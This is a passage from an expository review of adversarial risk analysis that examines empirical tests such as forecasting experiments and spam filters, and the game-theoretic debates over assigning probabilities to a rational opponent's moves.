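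Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues (2016) write in *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* that increasing the number of draws reduces the variability of the forecast but typically does little to protect the advice against doubtful inputs. A forecast can have almost no variance and still be wrong, and the error can be found only by observing what the rival does.

### Forecasting three public figures

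In April 2019 Gomez and colleagues made that check with people, in an experiment that they published in 2024. They brought 96 members of the public to a laboratory in Spain and asked them about three decisions that well-known people might take in the next 30 days:

- whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call elections;
- whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana-based drink;
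- whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would take part in a hard-court competition.

For each question, participants first judged directly how likely the person was to act. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act (B) and the person's actual chance of success (C). Finally, they answered the direct question again. They gave all answers in steps of 10 percentage points and earned more if their forecasts proved accurate.

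B and C correspond to u and π in the attack-or-stay-out problem. Gomez and colleagues combined them in four ways. The table shows what each rule gives for someone who thinks that May would need a 60% chance of winning and has a 40% chance:

| Rule | Probability that she acts | Forecast in the example | Accuracy compared with direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with B and C taken as exact | 1 if C is greater than B, 0 if it is smaller | 0% | Worse |
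| ARA | The chance that C is greater than B, allowing for error in both | 16%, if the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 20 points | Better |
| Proportional | C/(B + C) | 40% | Better |
| Logit | e^C/(e^B + e^C) | 45% | Better |

Paté-Cornell and Guikema used the proportional rule for terrorist threats. For the ARA rule, Gomez and colleagues set the size of the error from how much each participant claimed to know about the subject, rather than asking participants how unsure they were of B and C.

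Gomez and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 95% intervals for the ARA, proportional and logit rules all showed an improvement on direct judgement, with no major difference among the three. The rule that took B and C as exact did worse. The paper shows the size of the gains in a chart, without figures in the text.

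The failure of the first rule is further evidence against solving the rival's problem only once, with best guesses. The rule may have failed partly because people do not maximise expected utility. *Modeling Adversaries in Counterterrorism Decisions Using Prospect Theory* (2016) cites experiments in which unaided people depart from it in regular ways. But the experiment cannot separate this explanation from another, because a rule that always answers 0% or 100% would also score badly if people did maximise expected utility and the participants had merely misjudged B and C.

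It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from thinking about the other person's reasons. The three successful rules give less extreme forecasts than the rule that failed, which limits the damage from a confident mistake. The logit rule, for example, always gives a forecast between 27% and 73%. Suppose one participant gives 10% and another 90% to something that does not happen. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. If an analyst moves both forecasts halfway towards 50%, to 30% and 70%, the average score improves to 0.29 without any further thought about the other person's reasons.

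Gomez and colleagues noticed this effect. Their rules helped the worst forecasters and harmed the best, and the logit rule had the strongest effect in both directions. They did not compare their rules with one that only moved the direct answers towards 50%. That comparison would have shown whether B and C added anything.

The new forecasts were also not good in absolute terms. Under each of the four rules, about half of them scored worse than a constant 50%. Gomez and colleagues got a better Brier score, 0.194, by averaging the forecasts of the participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions. That is about as good as giving what actually happened a probability of 56% each time. But the Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, so some of this improvement would have come from averaging alone.

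The direct answers were often inconsistent with the reasons participants gave. In 30% of the 288 cases, a participant thought the person's chance of success was high enough to act on but put the probability of acting below one half, or the reverse. About 64% of participants did this at least once. When Gomez and colleagues asked for the direct forecast a second time, 69% of participants did not change it. Those who changed it improved their scores by 0.05 on average. There was no comparison group that thought again without considering B and C, so the improvement may come from having a second try.

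The largest limitation is that the 96 people forecast only three events, and the action in question did not happen in any of them. May called no general election that spring, Coca-Cola announced no such drink, and Nadal was playing on clay. With so few events, a method that happened to produce lower probabilities would look skilful. The rules could have ranked differently on three events in which the person acted.

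The participants were also not opponents of the people they were forecasting, and could not change what May or Nadal wanted to do. A defender needs to know how the attack probability changes when she adds a guard or a security key, and this experiment did not test such forecasts.

### Choices made with the wrong inputs

An analyst who cannot observe real attackers can still test a decision by changing the attacker in the model. Ekin and colleagues did this for the organisation that chooses among ten levels of protection. If the organisation assumes it knows the hacker's taste for risk and estimates of success exactly, it chooses level 8. They tested that choice against 10,000 altered hackers, whose taste for risk ranged from none to twice the assumed strength and whose estimates of success varied slightly. Level 8 was the best choice against only 25% of them, while level 9 was best against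 42% and level 7 against 16%.

The 42% is the share of the range from 0 to 2 in which the hacker's risk coefficient is high enough, above about 1.15, for him to attack level 8 if his estimates of success stay at their original values. Against such a hacker, level 8 is as bad for the defender as a certain cost of €1.88 million, while level 9 would have deterred him for €500,000. Buying level 9 when the hacker cares only about his average gain wastes just €200,000, because she could have bought level 5 instead.

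A defender who uses ARA gives an attack at level 8 a probability of roughly 40% and buys level 9. She still buys level 9 when Ekin and colleagues make her much less sure of the hacker's estimates.

However, the test favours her because the altered hackers' taste for gambling comes from the same range that she assumes. She picks the level with the best average result over that range, so she is bound to do well against hackers drawn from it. A harder test would draw them from a range she did not expect. For example, if their risk coefficients ran only from 0 to 1, almost none would attack level 8, and she would have done better to buy it. Her mistake would cost her only €50,000, so in this problem her choice holds up fairly well even when her assumptions are wrong.

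Banks and colleagues cite this example as evidence that game-theoretic solutions are often sensitive to what the analyst assumes about the opponent. The example supports that claim for a defender who assumes she knows the hacker's aims. But Ekin and colleagues explain that when the attacker sees the defence first, an analyst can treat each draw as one of Harsanyi's types and the defender's distribution as the common prior. A game theorist who allowed for the same range of hackers would therefore buy level 9 too, so the example really compares admitting uncertainty about the hacker with ignoring it.

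McLay, Rothschild and Guikema (2012), in *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis*, propose a method for a defender who cannot give probabilities for the attacker's aims and beliefs. She sets only upper and lower limits on each uncertain quantity and plans for the worst combination within those limits, using a level-k model of an attacker who sees her defence imperfectly. She does not have to choose a distribution, but wide limits can make her overspend, as the cautious planner did in the route example. The paper illustrates the method but does not test it against data.

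### Spam filters

ARA has been tested on real emails with simulated spammers. *Adversarial classification* uses a collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and a standard filter that learns which words are typical of spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that this filter is 88.6% accurate on unaltered mail. When the simulated spammers add one innocent-looking word to their messages, its accuracy falls to 76.1% and it misses half of the spam. A filter that uses ARA to work out which messages a spammer would have altered, and how, is 91.9% accurate on the same altered mail and misses 17.7% of the spam. When the spammers add two words, in tests on three different collections, the ARA filter is 82% to 96% accurate and the standard filter 53% to 80%. However, the simulated spammers follow the model that the ARA filter assumes, and their gains, costs and attitude to risk are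 set to the averages of the filter's distributions. I found no follow-up from 2025 or 2026 that tests the filter on messages altered by real spammers.

*Adversarial classification* also compares the ARA filter with one that assumes common knowledge of what the spammer believes about his chance of being caught. When his beliefs are close to the assumed ones, the two filters perform about equally, though an ARA filter that allows for too much uncertainty does worse. When his beliefs differ widely, the ARA filter is more accurate, and its accuracy stays above 89% throughout. A second test, designed to be less favourable to ARA, draws these differences from a uniform distribution instead of the beta distribution that the ARA filter assumes. The ARA filter is still more accurate when the differences are large, and its accuracy stays above 87%. In both tests the spammers' beliefs are centred on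 the assumed ones, so neither test covers spammers who are all mistaken in the same direction.

### Work by other researchers

Several researchers outside the founding group have examined the method, but mostly as a piece of modelling. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk*, applied event trees, influence diagrams, game theory and combined methods to the same examples of a government screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They compared what each method assumes, what the analyst has to judge and what the manager can learn from it. They found that the probabilities of a terrorist's decisions are hard to judge, especially when he adapts to the defence, and that ARA helps break this judgement into parts. This supports ARA as a way of organising an analysis, but the examples were illustrative,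 so there were no actual smugglers whose choices could show which method forecast best.

Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, use level-k reasoning to apply the method, including in cases where one side sees only part of the other's move. They report that it needs only modest computation and expert judgement, and illustrate it with a simple defender-attacker contest. This is useful evidence about the effort the method takes. The best outside support for its accuracy is still Wright and Leyton-Brown's work on step-by-step reasoning, which did not test the advice an analyst would base on it.

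There is even less evidence on whether following the advice leads to better results. In the convoy experiment and the other tests with computer players, the researchers themselves had programmed the opponents.

No known field test compares the results of a defender who used ARA against real opponents with those of another method. Security organisations may have run such tests without publishing them. The published cases do not fill this gap, because analysts often have to disguise the details. For example, Rios Insua and colleagues masked the Spanish document company's data for confidentiality and offer the case as a template for more complex problems.

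Field tests are possible but slow, because attacks are rare. The forecast for the tuna ship with one guard was an attack on 1.8% of voyages, while the published rate based on past incidents was 0.5%. Over 500 voyages by similar ships, the forecast implies about nine attacks and the published rate two or three. A fleet owner who recorded attempted attacks as well as captures could use that difference to help judge which rate is more accurate. Sealed-bid auctions would give quicker answers wherever the losing bids are public, because an analyst could forecast each rival's bid beforehand and score the forecast once the bids were opened.

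## Whether a rational opponent may be treated as a chance event

Some game theorists object to forecasting a rational opponent's choice, and would do so even if such forecasts had a long record of accuracy. They hold that he is not a chance event like the weather, and that a player who puts probabilities on his moves has ignored what she knows about him. The dispute began in the journal *Management Science* 27 years before the first paper on ARA.

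### The exchange of 1982 and 1983

Kadane and Larkey held that a player needs only her utilities and her probabilities for what will happen, whether she faces an opponent or a fire. Her opinions about what her opponent thinks of her matter only if they change her forecast of his move. According to Larrouy and Lecouteux's *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (2017), Kadane and Larkey wanted economists to ask where such beliefs come from and to look for answers in fields like cognitive psychology.

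John Harsanyi replied in the same issue, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. Game theorists' solution concepts, such as the Nash equilibrium, try to state what it means to act rationally when all the players expect each other to act rationally. He wrote that rejecting these concepts means throwing away the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that game theory can help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

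The two sides were partly answering different questions. Harsanyi asked what a player should believe if she knows that everyone is rational and expects her to be rational too, while Kadane and Larkey asked what she should do with the beliefs she has. In *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, the philosopher Isaac Levi summarises Kadane and Larkey's position as holding that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines which probabilities a player should assign to the others' choices, and that whether the others are rational, or think her rational, is an empirical question.

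Kadane and Larkey published a one-page reply, and Harsanyi closed the exchange in that issue with *Rejoinder to Professors Kadane and Larkey* (Harsanyi, 1982). The next year, in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, Kadane and Larkey argued that researchers often confuse how people ought to decide with how they do decide, and that the confusion persists because researchers test their models badly. Applied to Harsanyi's point, this means that a proof that a rational man would attack the second site is not yet a reason to expect this man to attack it.

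In 1983, Roth and Schoumaker's *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* brought empirical results into the argument. The same year, Michael Rothkopf, who was mainly concerned with bidding, proposed a middle course in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*. He described two models in which competitors are influenced by both rational analysis and other things. An ARA analyst who averages over several kinds of rival, some strategic and some not, takes a similar approach.

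### How much of Harsanyi's information the method uses

An expert who guesses that an attack has a 40% chance may well be ignoring the opponent's rationality, which Harsanyi wanted to keep in the analysis. The ARA simulation keeps much of it, because the opponent takes his best action in every draw. If the decision-maker thinks he also expects her to be rational, she can model him as solving her problem before his own. She need not assume that any of this is common knowledge.

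The game theorist Roger Myerson argued in his 1991 textbook that a decision-maker cannot predict her opponents' choices until she knows what an intelligent person would expect her to do, which is the problem she started with. He concluded that she must give up forecasting and solve everyone's problem at once. Shouqiang Wang quotes this passage at length in his 2011 Duke University master's thesis, *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*. Wang agrees that the solutions to her problem and her opponents' must fit together, but answers that she can achieve this by mirroring, using only her own information.

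Even a player who uses all of Harsanyi's information may end up without a forecast. Larrouy and Lecouteux give the example of a stag hunt, in which two players each choose A or B. They score 3 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A scores 0 and the other scores 2. If one player believes her opponent will choose A with probability p, then A is worth 3p to her and B is worth 2p + (1 − p), so she should choose A when p is above one half. Both pairs of matching choices are Nash equilibria, and two rational players who expect each other to be rational could settle on either. She therefore still needs a value for p, and her experience of this opponent is a better source for it than the assumption that he is rational.

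Harsanyi later worked with Reinhard Selten on a theory that selects one equilibrium in each game, but whether a given opponent plays that equilibrium is again a question of fact.

Larrouy and Lecouteux suggest that players forecast each other by what psychologists call simulation. A player imagines having her rival's aims and beliefs, works out what she would then choose, and predicts that he will choose the same. This is close to a single draw in adversarial risk analysis, which samples many possible versions of the rival. They also report experiments in which people who forecast this way overestimate how much others resemble them. Sampling many versions of the rival protects her against this error only if some of them are unlike her.

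### When he sees her move

Suppose the rival sees her action before he chooses. Let θ be one possible set of utilities and beliefs he might have, which game theorists call his type, and let F(θ) be its probability. If he is of type θ, his best reply to her action d is a*(d,θ).

A game theorist looking for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which he replies as well as he can to every d works out what d is worth to her against each type, and averages:

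Σ_θ F(θ) ψ_D(d, a*(d,θ))

An ARA analyst first sorts the types by what they would do. The forecast p_D(a|d) is the total probability of the types whose best reply to d is a. She then averages over his actions:

Σ_a ψ_D(d,a) p_D(a|d) = Σ_a Σ_{θ: a*(d,θ) = a} ψ_D(d,a) F(θ)

Each type has one best reply once ties are broken, which both analysts must do in the same way, so each θ appears exactly once in the double sum. Summing directly over the types, as the game theorist does, therefore gives the same total. Banks and colleagues show this for continuous quantities by exchanging the order of two integrals.

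In the route example, the game theorist would go through a million simulated criminals, record −162.32 for each of the 660,000 who attack a user without a key and 0 for the rest, and average these values. The ARA analyst would first count the attackers to get an attack probability of 0.66, then multiply it by −162.32, which gives the same result, −107.13.

The game theorist needs only F here, which can be the user's own opinion, and not a common prior. The criminal can see whether the user has a key, and nothing else about her affects what he gains, so his beliefs about her aims don't affect his choice.

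The equivalence can fail if she knows something relevant to his gains. In the two-site example, the attacker sees resources leave Site 1 and wonders why she moved them, so his beliefs about her matter again. It can also fail if she thinks her rival might not choose his best reply, as with a burglar who always uses the front door. A game theorist could include this burglar only by inventing a utility that makes the front door his best choice.

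### When they move at the same time

A rival who cannot see the decision maker's move has to act on his beliefs about it. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires those beliefs to come from the common prior and to be right about what each of her types would do. ARA requires neither and uses her own estimate of what he believes.

In the air-marshal example, most of the hijackers put the chance of marshals at about two thirds. The defender therefore forecasts a 75% chance of an attempt, and given that forecast she should always use marshals. So the hijackers she imagines are wrong about her. ARA allows this, but a game theorist does not, because hijackers who shared her information could repeat her calculation and know what she would do. The hijackers who sought an equilibrium and knew her utilities made an attempt 31% of the time. To choose between 75% and 31%, she has to decide how much real hijackers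 know about her.

The mirroring solution and the Bayes-Nash equilibrium are sometimes almost the same. In Wang's example, a convoy commander chooses between two roads and an insurgent mines one of them. The insurgent's payoffs and his beliefs about the commander's payoffs have three possible combinations, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. He mines the first road with probability 30.0% in the mirroring solution and, on average, 30.1% in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

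Even so, the advice differs for one possible commander. Under a common prior, she can infer his payoffs from her own, and she raises the probability that he mines the first road to 4/13 (30.8%). The two roads are then equally good for her, and in equilibrium she takes the first 58% of the time. With the mirrored forecast of 30.0%, the first road is worth 4.9 to her and the second 4.8, so she always takes the first.

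### Bluffing against a player one knows

Wang's other application is a simplified form of poker that the mathematician Émile Borel studied in 1938. Bart and Lisa each put one unit in the pot and draw a number between 0 and 1 that the other cannot see. Bart either folds and loses his unit, or bets a fixed amount. If he bets, Lisa either folds or calls by matching the bet. If she calls, the higher number wins. Bart is the decision-maker and Lisa the rival.

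Suppose the bet is two units. The classical answer is the minimax strategy, which gives a player the best guaranteed average result. Lisa should call with any number above 0.5. Bart can bet with any number above 0.25, and his bets between 0.25 and 0.5 are bluffs, because they lose whenever she calls. He loses a quarter of a unit per round on average because he has to act first, and no play of hers can make him lose more.

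An ARA analyst instead asks how Lisa actually plays. Suppose she calls with numbers above y. If Bart bets with a number x below y, he wins one unit when she folds and loses three when she calls, for an average of y − 3(1 − y) = 4y − 3. If x is above y, he also wins three units when she calls with a number between y and x, so his average is 6x − 2y − 3. Folding gives −1, so he should bet whenever his average from betting is above −1.

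| Lisa calls above | Bart's best rule | His average, best rule | His average, minimax rule | Best rule, if Lisa finds it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (rash) | Bet above 0.42 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| 0.50 (minimax) | Bet above 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| 0.75 (timid) | Always bet | 0.19 | −0.06 | −0.33 |

Wang proves that for any size of bet, Bart can expect more than the minimax value if Lisa is too rash or too timid and he knows it. Against a timid Lisa he makes a profit, although the game favours her.

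In the middle row, betting with a number below 0.5 earns −1, the same as folding, so on this forecast Bart is indifferent between bluffing and folding. If he never bluffs and Lisa notices, she will call only with a number above 2/3, and his average loss will grow to a third of a unit. He may as well make the minimax bluffs, since they don't lower his expected payoff on his own forecast.

The last column shows how much Bart loses if he is wrong about Lisa. Always betting earns him 0.25 more than the minimax rule if she is timid. If she has guessed that he always bets, she calls above 1/3, and always betting earns him 0.17 less. Always betting is therefore the better of the two rules if he is more than 40% sure that she is timid. Wang quotes a 1952 remark by the statistician I. J. Good that one would probably use minimax solutions when fairly confident that the opponent was a good player, which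 would make minimax play itself a response to a forecast.

### Why the method avoids dominated actions

Suppose that d′ is at least as good for her as d whatever he does, and better for at least one of his actions. If he cannot see her move, she uses the same forecast for both, and the difference between their expected utilities is

ψ_D(d′) − ψ_D(d) = Σ_a p_D(a) [ψ_D(d′,a) − ψ_D(d,a)]

No bracket is negative, and at least one is positive. If every p_D(a) is also positive, the sum is positive, so d cannot be the best choice. Banks and colleagues state this result.

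The condition on the forecast matters when the two actions differ only against something he is unlikely to do. Suppose two locks cost the same and stop the same burglars, except that one also defeats lock-picking. If she gives lock-picking zero probability, the locks have the same expected utility and she may buy the worse one. A simulation with too few draws can easily produce such a zero. The analyst should therefore look for dominated actions directly in the table of her expected utilities, before using the forecast. If d′ is better than d against every action of his, the proof works without the condition.

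The proof also depends on factoring out p_D(a). This is impossible when he sees her move and the forecast varies with it, which is why the fake security key could be worth buying.

### An opponent who reasons as she does

Her forecast might also vary with her action even when he cannot see it. Suppose two prisoners in separate rooms each choose to stay silent or to confess. They score 3 each if both stay silent and 1 each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner scores 4 and the other scores 0. If she assigns the same probability p to his silence whichever action she takes, her expected score is 3p if she stays silent and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 if she confesses. Confessing dominates silence, so it is better whatever p is, in this case by exactly 1.

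Now suppose he thinks so much like her that she assigns probability r to his making the same choice she does. If she puts that into the formula, silence is worth 3r and confession is worth 4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r. Silence has the higher value when r is above 2/3. At r = 0.9, silence is worth 2.7 and confession 1.3, so she chooses silence, the dominated action.

Evidential decision theorists accept this. They hold that she should weigh each outcome by its probability given her act, and her silence is good evidence that he stays silent too. If she is right about r, prisoners in her position who stay silent score 2.7 on average, and those who confess score 1.3.

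Causal decision theorists reply that she should consider only what her action can cause. He may have signed his confession an hour ago, and whatever he has done, she gains 1 by confessing. Confessors do worse on average because they tend to face other confessors, and none of them would have done better by staying silent. Both camps calculate expected utility the same way but disagree about which probabilities to use.

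ARA, as published for simultaneous moves, follows the causal reading. No arrow runs from her decision to his, and her forecast of his choice is the same whatever she chooses. She can still learn from the resemblance between them. If she notices that she is inclined to stay silent, she may raise her probability that he is silent to 0.9 before she decides. Confession then has an expected utility of 3.7 and silence 2.7.

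That calculation also shows that silence is not ratifiable, meaning it no longer looks best once she knows she has chosen it. Confession is ratifiable, because once she has chosen it she expects him to confess with probability 0.9, and she then does better by confessing (1.3) than by staying silent (0.3). Larrouy and Lecouteux argue that rational players need not limit themselves to ratifiable choices. A player who forecasts by imagining herself in the other's place can reasonably form beliefs that vary with her own act. Such players can justify any pair of choices that both prefer to a Nash equilibrium, including mutual silence.

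An analyst who adopts their view gives up the dominance result. This would rarely matter in security work, because the attacker's aims differ from the defender's and nobody would expect him to copy her. It could matter when two similar firms set prices on the advice of the same consultant.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

The usual justification for using probabilities is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. If a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, she chooses as though she had a utility for every outcome and a probability for every state of the world. In a game, the opponent's actions take the place of the states. Mariotti (1995), in *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality*, argues that the theorem does not carry over to games. He shows that two of the less controversial axioms, one of which requires her to rank all acts consistently,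 conflict with elementary principles of game theory.

A made-up game shows how a clash can arise. Rowena chooses A, B or C, and Colin tries to guess which. He scores 1 for answering A with x, B with y or C with z, and nothing otherwise. Her scores are:

| Her action | He plays x | He plays y | He plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

To discover her preferences, an observer lets her choose between two actions at a time, and Colin knows which two. If they are A and B, Colin will not play z, and she does better with A against x or y. If they are B and C, he will not play x, and she does better with B. If they are C and A, he will not play y, and she does better with C. Each choice is sensible, but she has chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, so her choices do not rank the actions.

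The problem arises because the observer changed Colin's behaviour every time he changed the options. Within the full game, she has one forecast and a consistent ranking. If she gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then C is worth 1.2, A is worth 1.1 and B is worth 0.7. This is enough for an ARA analyst, because the advice concerns only the game she is playing. But Savage's theorem does not establish that she must have such a forecast, because it relies on comparing acts with the states held fixed.

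Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, repairs the argument with an idea of Pierpaolo Battigalli's. He imagines an exact copy of Rowena who bets on how Colin will play, but whose bets affect nobody else in the game. The observer can offer the copy any options he likes without giving Colin a reason to change his play, and her choices reveal her probabilities. One of the problems he can set her is identical to Rowena's own, so Rowena should decide with the same probabilities. The members of the public who forecast Theresa May's decisions for money were in a similar position to the copy, though they were not copies of anyone May was playing against.

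Hammond's argument requires a positive probability for every action of the opponent that the players cannot rule out as impossible. He suggests that these should include at least the actions that survive iterated deletion of strictly dominated actions. The dominance result above holds only under the stronger condition that every action has positive probability.

Mariotti (1997), in *Decisions in games*, still doubts that Savage's axioms can justify Bayesian methods in games and holds that other foundations are at least as convincing. He adds that anyone who does use Bayesian methods there should prefer the simpler versions. Grant, Meneghel and Tourky later built games inside Savage's framework without assuming any probabilities or payoffs, and proved that equilibria exist in them. This shows that the framework can accommodate games, but it does not answer Mariotti's objection. The published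 version, *Savage games* (2016), disclaims any aim of justifying how people decide under uncertainty about each other's strategies.

### Betting on the opponent

In *Assessing Strategic Risk* (2005), Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze trace the difficulty to the definition of subjective probability. A player's probability for an event is the number p at which she is indifferent between a dollar with objective probability p, from a roulette wheel for example, and a dollar if the event happens. When the event is an opponent's move, the offer of a dollar gives her a new stake in what he does, and he may play differently if he learns of it. Aumann and Drèze say that none of the earlier writers they cite, including Mariotti, Kadane and Larkey, seems to have noticed this.

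They illustrate it with a game in which two players score 7 each if they settle on one pair of actions, 1 each if they settle on another, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. One expects them to choose the pair that pays 7. Each player then gets a side bet that pays 8 if the other chooses the action from the pair that pays 1. That pair now pays 9 each and looks like the natural one to choose. The bets were meant to measure the players' beliefs, but they may have changed what the players should believe.

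Aumann and Dreze do not think that keeping the bet secret solves the problem. If the opponent thinks she may have a bet, the game has already changed. If he knows that she has none, then she has none, because nobody can know something false. This last step is less convincing than the rest, because an opponent can be confident and mistaken, and people make wagers and buy insurance every day without their competitors hearing about it.

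A better reply is to make the bet very small. Nau, in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, infers players' beliefs from the bets they would accept at any small stake an observer chose. A side bet of one cent would leave the 7s as attractive as before. A small bet works less well against an opponent who is nearly indifferent between two moves, and a player has little reason to think hard about so small a bet.

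In Aumann and Dreze's own remedy, the defender compares the actions she really has with lotteries over the outcomes of the game, so she needs no bets on the opponent. In the air-marshal problem, suppose she is indifferent between flying without marshals and a lottery with a 40% chance of a quiet year without marshals (utility 100) and a 60% chance of a successful hijacking without them (utility 10). The lottery is worth 46. Flying without marshals is worth 100 − 72q, where q is her probability of an attempt, so her q must be 0.75. Flying with marshals is worth 80 − 8q, so she can check this q by asking whether she values that option at 74.

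They prove that she has probabilities for the opponent's moves and maximises expected utility if her preferences among all such mixtures of actions and outcomes obey the usual axioms for utility, and she always prefers a mixture that does better whatever he does. The probabilities need not be unique. If two of his actions have the same results for her in every row, only the sum of their probabilities is fixed, which is all she needs for her decision.

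This remains a thought experiment. To observe her preference between two actions, someone would have to restrict her to those two, which would change the game again. Aumann and Dreze admit that they have no fully satisfactory answer. They compare preferences to mass and energy in physics, which nobody observes directly either, and ask only that the theory have observable consequences.

An ARA analyst avoids part of the problem by deriving the forecast of the rival's move from judgements about his costs, aims and beliefs. The defender could bet on what an attack costs the attacker without changing that cost. But when the two sides move at the same time, the forecast also depends on how likely he thinks each of her moves is, and he might well revise that if he heard what she had bet on.
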